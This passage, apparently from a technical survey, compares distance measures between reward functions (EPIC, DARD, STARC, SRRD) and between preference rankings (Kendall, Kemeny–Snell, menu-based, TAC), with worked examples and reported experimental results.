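|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparison | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
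| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned reward functions, the two with small distances produced good policies and the two with large distances produced bad ones, including in the maze that was not used to measure the distances. Changing the coverage distribution changed each distance by less than a factor of two and did not change their order.

NPEC and ERC were less stable than EPIC when the coverage distribution changed. By NPEC, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage. The same ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5 for ERC, and from about 8 to about 5 for EPIC.

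The AIRL results also show that a policy trained alongside a reward can make the reward look better than it is. AIRL trains a policy while it learns each reward, and those policies scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were probably adequate along the routes the original policies took and poor elsewhere.

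I would be cautious about reading much more precision into the distances. Under mixed coverage, the correlation with the true reward is about 0.67 for the state-only AIRL reward and about −0.60 for the other AIRL reward. Yet in the original maze, the returns of policies trained on these two rewards differ by only 3.4 points, and both policies fail. In the changed maze, policies trained on the preference reward beat those trained on the true reward, which shows that returns also depend on how well training went.

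### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues designed the reward function in the last row, Mirage, to make their own measures fail. It matches the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than the true reward at the goal. That state is far from where the agent starts, on the other side of the wall, and off the best route to the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches it, and the expert policy is even less likely to reach it.

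With expert coverage, Mirage's distance from the true reward, times 1,000, is 0.05, the same as the estimate for the true reward against itself. With random coverage it is 17.0, about half the distance for regression, the best of the learned rewards. The 95% interval for that result is wide, from 3.49 to 35.2, because it depends on a few rare visits. But policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the original maze, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward. Training moves a policy towards the highest reward, so an error in a state that the coverage distribution rarely includes can determine the policy's entire behaviour. In the regret bound, K is very large for a policy that goes to the mirage state, because it takes steps with almost no coverage weight.

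The mixture gave 397. The expert part often takes the agent round the wall, and the random part makes it wander from there, so the sample includes the mirage. Gleave and colleagues fairly reply that any black-box test of a reward function can only detect errors on steps it visits, and that training a policy and watching it has the same limitation.

Still, the mixture worked because it happened to include positions near this trap. They also tried four deliberately poor coverage distributions, and in all of them Mirage was closer to the true reward than any learned function. One of these gave Mirage a distance of 0.06 on the multiplied scale, although it drew positions independently at random, which sounds broad. So under six of the seven distributions, someone choosing by EPIC distance would have picked Mirage over all four learned reward functions.

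Poor coverage can also make a good function look bad. When the random behaviour was confined to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 705, about the same as for an unrelated function. The true reward probably varies so little inside the square that small errors overwhelm the variation. This result shows that narrow coverage can underestimate similarity, whereas Gleave and colleagues warn that narrow coverage overestimates it and broad coverage underestimates it.

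### How researchers use it now

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls EPIC the pioneering work on distances between reward models. Researchers still use it where a true reward is available for comparison. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC distance as the score in a benchmark for predicting rewards from observations and a goal stated in language. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to models that use images to judge how well an agent is doing, and reports that fine-tuning brought them closer to the true reward in every environment tested.

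A smaller distance doesn't always mean training will go better, partly because EPIC is designed to ignore shaping. A reward given only at the goal is at distance zero from its shaped version, but an agent with limited training time may learn only from the shaped one.

An EPIC comparison also depends on the quality of the reference reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which language models write and revise reward functions for simulated robots. On walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Scripted robots earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. A new reward function could therefore be at distance zero from the benchmark's and still reward a robot for hopping backwards.

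## DARD, STARC and SRRD: taking account of how the world works

EPIC's averages include impossible steps, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward function learned from real steps can give the impossible ones almost any value.

Suppose a machine learns Ana's rewards by watching her kitchen and gets all four possible steps right. It has never seen the impossible step of washing up in a tidy kitchen and ending with a mess, and it guesses a reward of 3 for that step instead of −5. The guess can't affect any choice, but it raises EPIC's average for the tidy kitchen from −2.5 to −0.5, which changes the canonical reward for every other step. The learned function is therefore 0.31 away from Ana's, even if the coverage distribution includes only the four possible steps, for which the two functions give the same rewards.

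### DARD

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which takes the averages over steps that the environment allows. It needs a transition model, meaning a simulator or a learned predictor of where each action leads. Its formula is close to EPIC's:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

E stands for an average, A is a random action, S' is a state A could lead to from s, and S'' is a state A could lead to from s'. Like EPIC, DARD then computes the Pearson distance between the two transformed functions. In Ana's kitchen, DARD never uses the reward for the impossible step, so the distance between her function and the learned one is 0.

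The last term cancels what the other terms leave of the shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the original reward, and the first two terms in the brackets cancel that but leave γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S'). To remove this remainder, the last term uses the reward for moving from S' to S'', even though S'' is a state that follows s'. Some of these moves may therefore be impossible, though they should be less unrealistic than teleporting, because both states are close to the original step.

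The researchers tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. They measured how far several reward functions were from the true one, then trained policies on each function and scored them by the true reward. These are the results with coverage from random actions:

| Reward function | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Balls | Return, Balls | DARD, Reacher | EPIC, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
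|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, trained on impossible steps too | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preference comparison | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

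The two regression rows show that EPIC's distance depends on whether the training data included the impossible steps that EPIC uses. With those steps, EPIC gave a small distance in both environments. Without them, its distance in Bouncing Balls rose to 0.690, about the same as for an unrelated function, although policies trained on the two functions did equally well.

The evidence that DARD predicts performance is weaker. Only the last two rows are learned functions of the kind people would use in practice, so each environment tests only whether DARD puts two functions in the right order. EPIC also ordered them correctly in Bouncing Balls and failed only in Reacher, by a small margin. DARD's distances in Reacher were 0.050 and 0.064, a small difference given that one policy scored 82 and the other 33. The researchers also chose the inputs for the Bouncing Balls models so that impossible steps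 would cause trouble.

A learned transition model worked almost as well as the real one in most cases. But DARD does badly when neighbouring steps have similar rewards, as with a robot that moves in tiny increments and is rewarded for being near its goal. Subtracting the local average then leaves mostly the noise in the learned reward function.

### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

DARD removes potential shaping but not S'-redistribution, so it can still separate reward functions that rank every policy the same way. Skalse and colleagues designed a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, that ignore all the changes which leave the ordering of policies alone. There are three steps:

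1. Canonicalise: replace R with a representative c(R) that is the same for all functions differing only by shaping and redistribution. The function c has to be linear.
2. Normalise: divide c(R) by its size n(c(R)), which removes the effect of positive scaling. If c(R) is zero everywhere, it stays as it is.
3. Measure: take the distance m between the two results.

In symbols, d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)). The size n can be any norm, such as the sum of the absolute entries (L1), the square root of the sum of their squares (L2) or the largest absolute entry (L∞). It can also be the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies. The distance m can come from any norm too, or it can be any distance that stays within constant factors of one that does.

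The easiest canonical form to compute is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). It requires a fixed policy π, which can be any policy at all:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards for an agent that follows π, and the average is over the states S' that action a actually leads to. The result is how much the agent gains by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. If π is tossing a coin every evening, V is −25 in both states of Ana's kitchen. The result is then −2 + 25 − 22.5 = 0.5 for washing up and −0.5 for leaving the dishes. For Ben, the results are −1.5 and 1.5 respectively.

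Shaping doesn't change the result because it lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels whatever it added to the reward. Redistribution doesn't change it either, because the formula uses only the average over next states. Impossible steps have no influence, so the machine that assigned 3 instead of −5 to such a step is at distance 0 from Ana, and would be with any other number.

With the L2 norm used for both normalising and measuring, the distance runs from 0 to 2. Ana and Ben are 2 apart, the maximum. Cleo, who doesn't mind mess but finds washing up much worse in a messy kitchen, is 1.79 from Ana and 0.89 from Ben.

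### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues prove two theorems about every STARC metric, for environments with finitely many states and actions. The first is that all of them are sound, which means that a small distance rules out a large loss. Suppose that R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, so somebody guided by R₂ might switch from π₁ to π₂. Then:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

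The left side is the return lost in the switch, as measured by R₁. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst returns possible under R₁, so the theorem limits the loss as a fraction of that gap. U is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the two reward functions. EPIC's regret bound compares only the best policy for each reward function, whereas this one covers any pair of policies, including mediocre ones that a system might pass through during training.

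The second theorem is that all STARC metrics are complete, which means that a large distance always reflects a possible loss. There is a positive constant L such that, for any R₁ and R₂, we can find policies π₁ and π₂ where R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly and:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires a distance of zero between two functions that are both indifferent between all policies.

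Both theorems establish only that the constants U and L exist. Their values depend on the environment, the discount factor and the choice of c, n and m, so converting a distance of 0.1 into a maximum loss requires working out U first. The loss in the second theorem may also involve two policies that no sensible training process would produce.

### Why the angle matters

The proofs use occupancy measures, the discounted frequencies with which a policy takes each step. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point, and each reward function gives a direction in which returns rise. The points that policies can reach form a polytope, a solid shape with flat sides. Only the part of a reward function's direction that lies along this shape can affect choices, and the rest is shaping or redistribution. Every STARC metric matches, up to constant factors, the angle between these parts of the two reward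 functions being compared.

The argument for soundness starts with two standardised reward functions, R₁ and R₂, that are a small distance apart. Any policy's return then differs between them by at most a small amount, k. If π₂ has a higher return than π₁ under R₂, switching from π₁ to π₂ can lower the return under R₁ by at most 2k, because the differences for the two policies can add up, as in EPIC's bound. Undoing the normalisation turns this limit into a share of the gap between R₁'s best and worst returns.

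The argument for completeness shows that a wide angle between the arrows makes a large loss possible. The polytope has an interior, so a small ball fits inside it. Two policies at opposite ends of the ball can lie on a line along which R₂'s returns don't change. If the arrows are at an angle θ, R₁'s returns change along that line in proportion to sin θ, so the loss from choosing the worse policy grows with the angle up to 90°. Beyond 90°, R₂ gives a higher return to the worse of the two policies in the ball whose R₁ returns differ most.

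### The case against EPIC, and the reply

EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense, and changing the norm would not fix it. In the kitchen example, we can add 1,000 to both Ana's and Ben's rewards for washing up in a tidy kitchen and ending with a mess, which can't happen. Ana and Ben still rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. But their reward functions now share one very large entry, so with equal weight on every combination their EPIC distance falls from 0.36 to about 0.002. With weight on the possible steps only, it falls from 1 to about 0.004, because the entry still affects the averages.

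EPIC's own regret bound still holds, because the extra 1,000 also increases the typical size of the rewards, which appears on the bound's right-hand side. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss shouldn't be compared with the typical size of the rewards. Losing 10 is serious if the best and worst policies are 10 apart, however large the rewards are on steps that never occur.

A good defence of EPIC, which Skalse and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that it was designed to be independent of how the environment works. If a burst pipe could flood the kitchen while somebody washes up, Ana and Ben would both be delighted to wash up, and their agreement would matter. A measure that ignores impossible steps can't detect this kind of agreement or disagreement.

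The reply is only a partial defence of EPIC, which can still assign a nonzero distance to two reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment. For example, two functions might give reward only for one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent stays where it is and a small positive amount if it moves to a second state, and the other swaps these rewards. Whatever the transition probabilities, both favour taking that action as often as possible, so they rank policies the same way.

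When a reward function will be used in a new environment, Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the STARC distance with that environment's transitions. VAL needs only samples of those transitions. This approach is reasonable for a robot moving to a known factory, but it helps less with a machine that may later learn to delay buses, because nobody can sample the effects of abilities the machine doesn't have yet.

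They also criticize DARD separately. It has no proven regret bound, applying its transformation twice may give a different result from applying it once, and a transformed function may not rank policies as the original did. They also construct a loop of three states in which actions make no difference, so any two reward functions rank the policies identically, yet DARD can assign a nonzero distance to functions that differ only on impossible steps. This example is a little unfair because it requires a coverage distribution that includes impossible steps, while the DARD experiments took their coverage from steps that agents had made.

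### Testing the distances against regret

To see how much this matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics, built by combining different canonical forms, normalisations and distances. They generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. Two random reward functions are almost always nearly unrelated, so the researchers also moved from one towards the other in 16 equal steps to get closer pairs. For each pair, they computed the regret from following the best policy for one function when the other determines the rewards, averaged over both directions. They then measured how well each pseudometric correlated with this regret.

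| Canonical form | Correlation, L2 throughout | Best choice of norms | Worst choice of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

The table leaves out versions without normalisation, which all did poorly. VAL beat EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations that Skalse and colleagues tried, but the choice of norms often mattered more than the choice of canonical form. One version of DARD did better than VAL with L2. The best pseudometric removes shaping but not redistribution, so it is not a STARC metric. Its norm weights each step by its probability, which has much the same effect as ignoring impossible steps. VAL's clearest advantage is that it never did very badly.

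The design also favoured VAL. In these environments an action realistically leads to about five of the 32 states, but the reward functions had random values for all 32. Roughly five-sixths of each function was therefore noise that affects EPIC but not VAL. Learned reward functions also contain such noise, as the DARD experiments showed, though probably less of it.

A second test used Reacher, where the states and actions are continuous and Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances by sampling. These are their estimates of the distance from the true reward, next to the exact values where theory supplies one:

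| Reward function | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 | Unknown |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 if unrelated |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order but far from the exact values. Two functions with identical preferences got a distance of 0.90 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues suspect this is because the estimate sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the reversed reward is too low. Noise in the two canonical rewards would account for both errors, since it weakens any correlation between them and pulls every distance towards 1.41, the value for unrelated functions. The estimates correspond to correlations of about 0.60 and −0.46,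 instead of the exact values of 1 and −1.

A noisy estimate of a machine's values would make them look unrelated to people's values, even if the two were identical. Anyone comparing the machine's distance from people with the distances between people would have to deal with this noise first.

### SRRD: when most steps are missing from the data

Another difficulty is that a sampled dataset usually contains only a small part of what could happen. A grid of 100 squares with four actions has 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that can only move to a neighbouring square will make fewer than 400 of them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC and DARD both work less well when steps are missing. EPIC's estimate adds up the rewards in the data but divides by the number of steps there would be if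 none were missing, so each missing step counts as a reward of zero and the shaping no longer cancels.

They illustrate this with an eight-state example in which the true reward is 1 for every step, with random shaping added. With complete data, EPIC gives the same canonical reward every time. The standard deviation of its canonical rewards is 2.84 when a third of the steps are missing and 7.36 when 77% are missing.

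Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over the steps that follow one another in the data:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s' and s, respectively. S₃ contains every state where a step in the data begins, and S₄ contains the states that follow those. S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. The first three terms in the brackets serve the same purpose as EPIC's, but because they average over different sets of states, they leave some shaping behind. The other four terms cancel it. Only the last two terms use steps that may be missing from the data, and some of those steps are bound to be present because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄.

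Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove bounds on the shaping that remains when data are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the error relative to the canonical reward is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. In the proof, the worst-case leftover shaping is 2M for both SRRD and DARD. SRRD's bound is half as large only because its formula has twice as many terms, which doubles the largest canonical reward that the error is divided by. Nyanhongo and colleagues concede that the ranking may not hold in practice.

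The experiments are better evidence. They compared samples from a reward function with samples from a shaped copy, in a 20 × 20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls. The true distance between the two functions is 0, and SRRD's estimates approached it with much less data than DARD's or EPIC's. When agents could move only to neighbouring states, the data covered less than 10% of all combinations however long the agents ran, and EPIC did hardly better than comparing the raw rewards.

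They then used the distances to identify agents. Given a reward function that described an unknown agent's behaviour, a program found the nearest labelled reward functions and chose the most common label among them. The tests covered 28 cases, with four kinds of reward function in each of seven domains, including the game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. In StarCraft II with the game's own score as the reward, SRRD identified 76.5% of the agents, DARD 69.5% and EPIC 67.4%.

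SRRD's advantage was usually smaller on reward functions inferred from behaviour, which may differ in ways that potential shaping can't explain. Nyanhongo and colleagues warn that random perturbations could also make similar functions look different. Like EPIC and DARD, SRRD doesn't account for S'-redistribution, so it would treat the passenger who dislikes late buses and the machine that is rewarded for them as having different values, even when no policy can affect the bus.

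The SRRD paper leaves STARC out of its experiments because VAL requires the long-run value of a policy, and calculating this can take about as much work as training one. This is a fair objection for large environments, but VAL never has to improve the policy, so one can choose whichever policy is easiest to evaluate.

### Equally valid distances can disagree

Skalse and colleagues call their result "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure distances between reward functions. Their reason is that any two pseudometrics that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. If d₁ is complete, L₁ times d₁ is at most the worst-case loss, as a share of what is at stake. If d₂ is sound, the same loss is at most U₂ times d₂. Putting these together, and then swapping the roles of d₁ and d₂, gives:

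(L₂/U₁) × d₂ ≤ d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) × d₂

Mathematicians call two such distances bilipschitz equivalent. They are zero for the same pairs, and when one shrinks towards zero, so does the other. But the constants can be far apart, and within the range they allow, the two distances may rank the same pairs in opposite orders.

Two STARC metrics can both be sound and complete yet disagree about which of two valuers is closer to a third. For the one-off choice facing P, Q and R, the Pearson distance between two lists of utilities is a STARC metric, whatever positive weights the outcomes get. With equal weights, P is 0.18 from Q and 0.91 from R. If outcome d gets a hundredth of the weight of each of the others, P is 0.84 from Q and 0.35 from R, which makes R the closer of the two.

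If all four outcomes are available, the worst-case loss favours the equal weights, because acting on R can do more damage, by P's standards, than acting on Q. Q is indifferent between a for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of c and a 20% chance of d, and switching from a to the gamble loses 36% of the gap between P's best and worst outcomes. R prefers d to a, and switching from a to d loses the whole gap. If d is unavailable, P and R agree about every remaining choice, and Q's preferences are exactly the reverse of P's.

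## Distances between preference rankings

Sometimes a person's choices or answers reveal only a ranking of the outcomes, not their utilities. In the four-outcome example, P's ranking is a, b, c, d; Q's is c, b, a, d; and R's is d, a, b, c.

### Reversed pairs and moved places

The Kendall distance is the share of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order. Four outcomes make six pairs. P and Q differ on the three pairs among a, b and c, and P and R differ on the three pairs that include d, so both distances are 3/6 = 0.5. Two random rankings are also 0.5 apart on average, so by this measure P is no closer to Q or R than it is, on average, to a random ranking.

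Spearman's footrule adds up the number of places each item moves. Between P's ranking and Q's, a and c each move two places, so the distance is 4. Between P's and R's, d moves three places and the others move one each, so it is 6.

Spearman's correlation squares the moves first. If S is the sum of the squares and n is the number of items:

ρ = 1 − 6S/(n³ − n)

S is 4 + 4 = 8 for P and Q, and 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 for P and R.

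| Valuers | Kendall distance | Footrule | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| P and R | 0.5 | 6 | −0.2 |
| Q and R | 1 | 8 | −1 |

Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation between two lists of ranks, so it treats the outcomes as evenly spaced. This describes P poorly, because P's three good outcomes are one point apart and d is eight points below the worst of them. The Pearson distance from P was 0.18 for Q and 0.91 for R using utilities, but it is 0.63 for Q and 0.77 for R using ranks.

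The tie in the Kendall column arises partly because there happen to be three good outcomes. Suppose these outcomes are dinners and we list ten instead of three, with P and R still ranking them alike and Q ranking them in reverse. P and Q now disagree about 45 of the 55 pairs, a distance of 0.82, while P and R disagree about only 10, a distance of 0.18. With only two dinners, Q would be closer to P than R is, at 0.33 against 0.67. The choice of items affects the Kendall distance in much the same way as the choice of coverage distribution affects EPIC.

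The footrule and the Kendall distance can't drift far apart, however. In 1977 Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved that if K is the number of reversed pairs and F is the footrule, then:

K ≤ F ≤ 2K

The upper limit holds because K is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Each swap moves two items by one place, so it adds at most 2 to the footrule. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, note that no tighter limits are possible. P and R are at the upper limit, with F = 6 and K = 3. Long reversed lists come close to the lower limit; reversing 100 items gives K = 4,950 and F = 5,000. Within these limits, the two measures can still differ on who is closer to whom, as they do for Q and R.

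### The axioms of Kemeny and Snell

Instead of picking a formula and then looking for faults, one can decide what a distance between rankings should do and find out which formulas comply. The mathematician John Kemeny did this in 1959, and published the proof with Laurie Snell three years later. Can and Storcken (2018), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, list five conditions:

1. Metric: the distance is a metric, so only identical rankings are at distance zero.
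2. Betweenness: if one ranking lies between two others, its distances from them add up to the distance between them. A ranking lies between two others if it keeps every preference they share and contains none that both lack.
3. Neutrality: renaming the items changes nothing.
4. Reducibility: only the part of the list where the rankings differ matters.
5. Normalisation: the smallest possible distance is 1.

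Only one distance, the Kemeny–Snell distance, meets all five conditions. To get from P's ranking to R's, we can move d up one place at a time, through a, b, d, c and a, d, b, c. Each ranking along the way lies between P's and R's, so the distances add up. Because rankings may contain ties, each swap passes through a ranking in which the two items are tied. Making the tie adds 1 to the distance and breaking it adds another 1, so each swap adds 2. P and R are therefore 6 apart, as are P and Q. For rankings without ties, the distance is twice the number of reversed pairs.

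A swap counts the same everywhere in the list, which is questionable. Dropping reducibility doesn't change this, because Can and Storcken proved that the other four conditions already single out the same distance. The two shortest routes from P's ranking to Q's show why. One swaps the items in first and second place, then second and third, then first and second again. The other swaps second and third, then first and second, then second and third again. Betweenness requires both routes to have the same total, which is possible only if swaps in the two positions count equally. Giving more weight to disagreements at the top therefore means giving up betweenness, at least in this strong form.

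*Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation* (2012) uses looser axioms, which allow exactly the weighted Kendall distances. These assign a weight to swapping each pair of neighbouring positions, and the distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of swaps that turns one into the other. *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation* uses another set of axioms and proves that a different distance is the only one that satisfies them. Such a proof supports using a distance only to the extent that its axioms are convincing.

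### Ties and missing items

Real rankings have gaps. Suppose a survey shows only that Tess puts d last, which leaves a, b and c tied. Ronald Fagin and colleagues devised two versions of the Kendall distance for such cases, and Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, give short formulas for both. One adds a penalty p, between 0 and 1, for every pair that is tied in one ranking but not in the other:

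K(p) = reversed pairs + p × (pairs tied only in the first + pairs tied only in the second)

Tess and P have no reversed pairs and three one-sided ties, so their distance is 3p. Tess is also 3p from Q, and P and Q are 3 apart. If p were below ½, the two distances through Tess would add up to 6p, which is less than 3, and this would break the triangle inequality. When p is ½, Tess's distance from either ranking is the expected number of reversals if she settled each tie by flipping a coin.

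The other version adds the larger of the two counts of one-sided ties instead of a fraction of both. This puts Tess at distance 3 from P, the same as Q, which would be her distance if the preferences the survey left out disagreed with P as much as possible.

Neither formula distinguishes a person who is indifferent between a and b from one who was never asked to compare them. Pairs that are tied in both rankings also add nothing to the distance. So if a survey asks two people only for their favourite and they give the same answer, the distance between their rankings is zero, whatever they think of the other options.

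Top-ten lists raise a similar problem, because two people's lists may have few items in common. A common remedy is to treat all the items missing from a list as tied for eleventh place. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, studied a range of distances for these lists and found that some violate the triangle inequality, but only to a limited extent. The remedy ranks everything off the list below everything on it. That is reasonable for search results, but a person listing ten important values may omit freedom from torture because it seems too obvious to mention.

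### Weights

Kumar and Vassilvitskii worked at Yahoo and wanted to compare orderings of search results, where a mistake at the top is costlier than one further down. They proposed three kinds of weight:

- An item can have a weight w, and a reversed pair then counts for the product of its two items' weights.
- A position can have a cost, so that moving past the first few places costs more than moving past later ones.
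- A pair of items can have a distance of its own, so that reversing two near-duplicates costs almost nothing.

Each kind of weight adds a judgement that the rankings don't contain. Item weights require someone to decide which outcomes are important, position weights where in the list a disagreement is serious, and similarity weights which outcomes are practically the same. The table applies these weights to the three valuers. For position weights, it uses the sequence of swaps with the lowest total weight, where the swaps have weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛ from the top down or from the bottom up. The units differ between rows, so distances can be compared only within a row.

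| Judgement | P to Q | P to R |
|---|---|---|
| d is three times as important as each other outcome | 3 | 9 |
| d is a third as important as each other outcome | 3 | 1 |
| Swaps near the top cost more | 1 | 0.875 |
| Swaps near the bottom cost more | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| a, b and c are 0.1 apart, and d is 1 from each | 0.3 | 3 |

Any of these judgements breaks the tie between Q and R, and they don't all break it the same way.

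Kumar and Vassilvitskii's own formula for positions differs slightly. It gives each item the average swap weight per place moved, then multiplies the two items' averages for every reversed pair. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) works through a four-item case with the same swap weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛. Swapping the top two items gives a distance of 1/4 and swapping the bottom two gives 1/64, so the top swap counts sixteen times as much.

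The formula awkwardly gives an item that stays in place a weight of 1, however much each position counts. Item b is second in both P and Q. When the bottom positions count more, Q is 0.41 from P and R is 0.26. If b had the same weight as a and c, Q would be 0.11 from P, closer than R.

Search engines have click data for setting weights. In Kumar and Vassilvitskii's data, people clicked on the first result 48.8% of the time, the second 14.6% and the tenth 2.7%. Across about 80,000 queries, weighted versions of the Kendall distance and the footrule agreed with each other more closely than the unweighted versions did. Kumar and Vassilvitskii had no independent standard for which orderings were really close, so this agreement doesn't show that the weights were right. Human values have no equivalent of the click rate, and giving more weight to the top may be a mistake, since the outcomes people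 most want to avoid are at the bottom.

### Counting choices from menus

The economists Nishimura and Ok derive the weights from what people would choose. Their paper *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2022) uses the 2020 American presidential election to illustrate the problem. Two Trump supporters who disagree only about which minor party is worse are as far apart in Kemeny–Snell distance as two people who disagree only about the order of their top two candidates, Trump and Biden. But the first two vote the same way, while the other two vote for opposite sides.

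They propose comparing the choices two people would make from every menu, meaning every set of two or more outcomes. The distance is the number of outcomes that one person would choose and the other would not, summed over all menus. Four outcomes make 11 menus. P and Q choose differently from the 8 menus that contain at least two of a, b and c. P and R choose differently from the 7 menus that contain d. Each of these menus adds 2 to the distance, because each person picks an outcome that the other does not, so P is 16 from Q and 14 from R. Q and R are 22 apart, the largest possible distance between strict rankings of four items.

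Listing every menu soon becomes impractical, because 20 outcomes make more than a million. For strict rankings of n items, Nishimura and Ok give a shortcut:

D = 2(2ⁿ − 1) − Σ 2^(k + 1)

The sum runs over the items, and k is the number of items that both people rank below a given item. With P and R, k is 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c and d, so D = 30 − (8 + 4 + 2 + 2) = 14.

The menu distance also handles indecision better. Under the standard extension of the Kemeny–Snell distance to incomplete rankings, a person who can't compare any of the four outcomes is 6 from P, as is a person who agrees with P except for swapping b and d. Under the menu distance, the undecided person is 17 from P and the other is 8.

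Nishimura and Ok's distance counts all menus equally, a judgement that has a drastic effect on long lists. They show that, for strict rankings, it is a weighted Kendall distance in which swapping two neighbouring outcomes adds twice as much to the distance as a swap one place lower. With 20 outcomes, a swap at the top adds 262,144 times as much as a swap at the bottom, because the two best outcomes appear together on 262,144 menus, while swapping the two worst changes the choice only when nothing else is available. Equal weighting also means that a typical menu contains about half of all possible outcomes, and few people ever face such a choice. Nishimura and Ok also allow weights for the outcomes themselves, so an analyst can, for example, make the major candidates count for more.

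### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

EPIC and the distances that followed it compare a reward function with a reference one, and nobody has a reference reward function for a person. A ranking is easier to get. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward function with a person's ranking of trajectories, which are histories of what an agent did. The reward function ranks the same trajectories by their returns. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau-b, a correlation that allows for ties:

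TAC = (A − B)/√((A + B + T₁)(A + B + T₂))

A is the number of pairs in the same order, B is the number in opposite order, T₁ is the number tied only by the reward function, and T₂ is the number tied only by the person. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Without ties it is 1 minus twice the Kendall distance, so P's TAC with either Q or R is 0. It can be computed from only the pairs that the person has compared. Positive scaling never changes it, and neither does potential shaping if the two trajectories in each pair begin in the same state or with the same mix of starting states.

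The items can also be gambles over trajectories. In an example from the paper, a car's return is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

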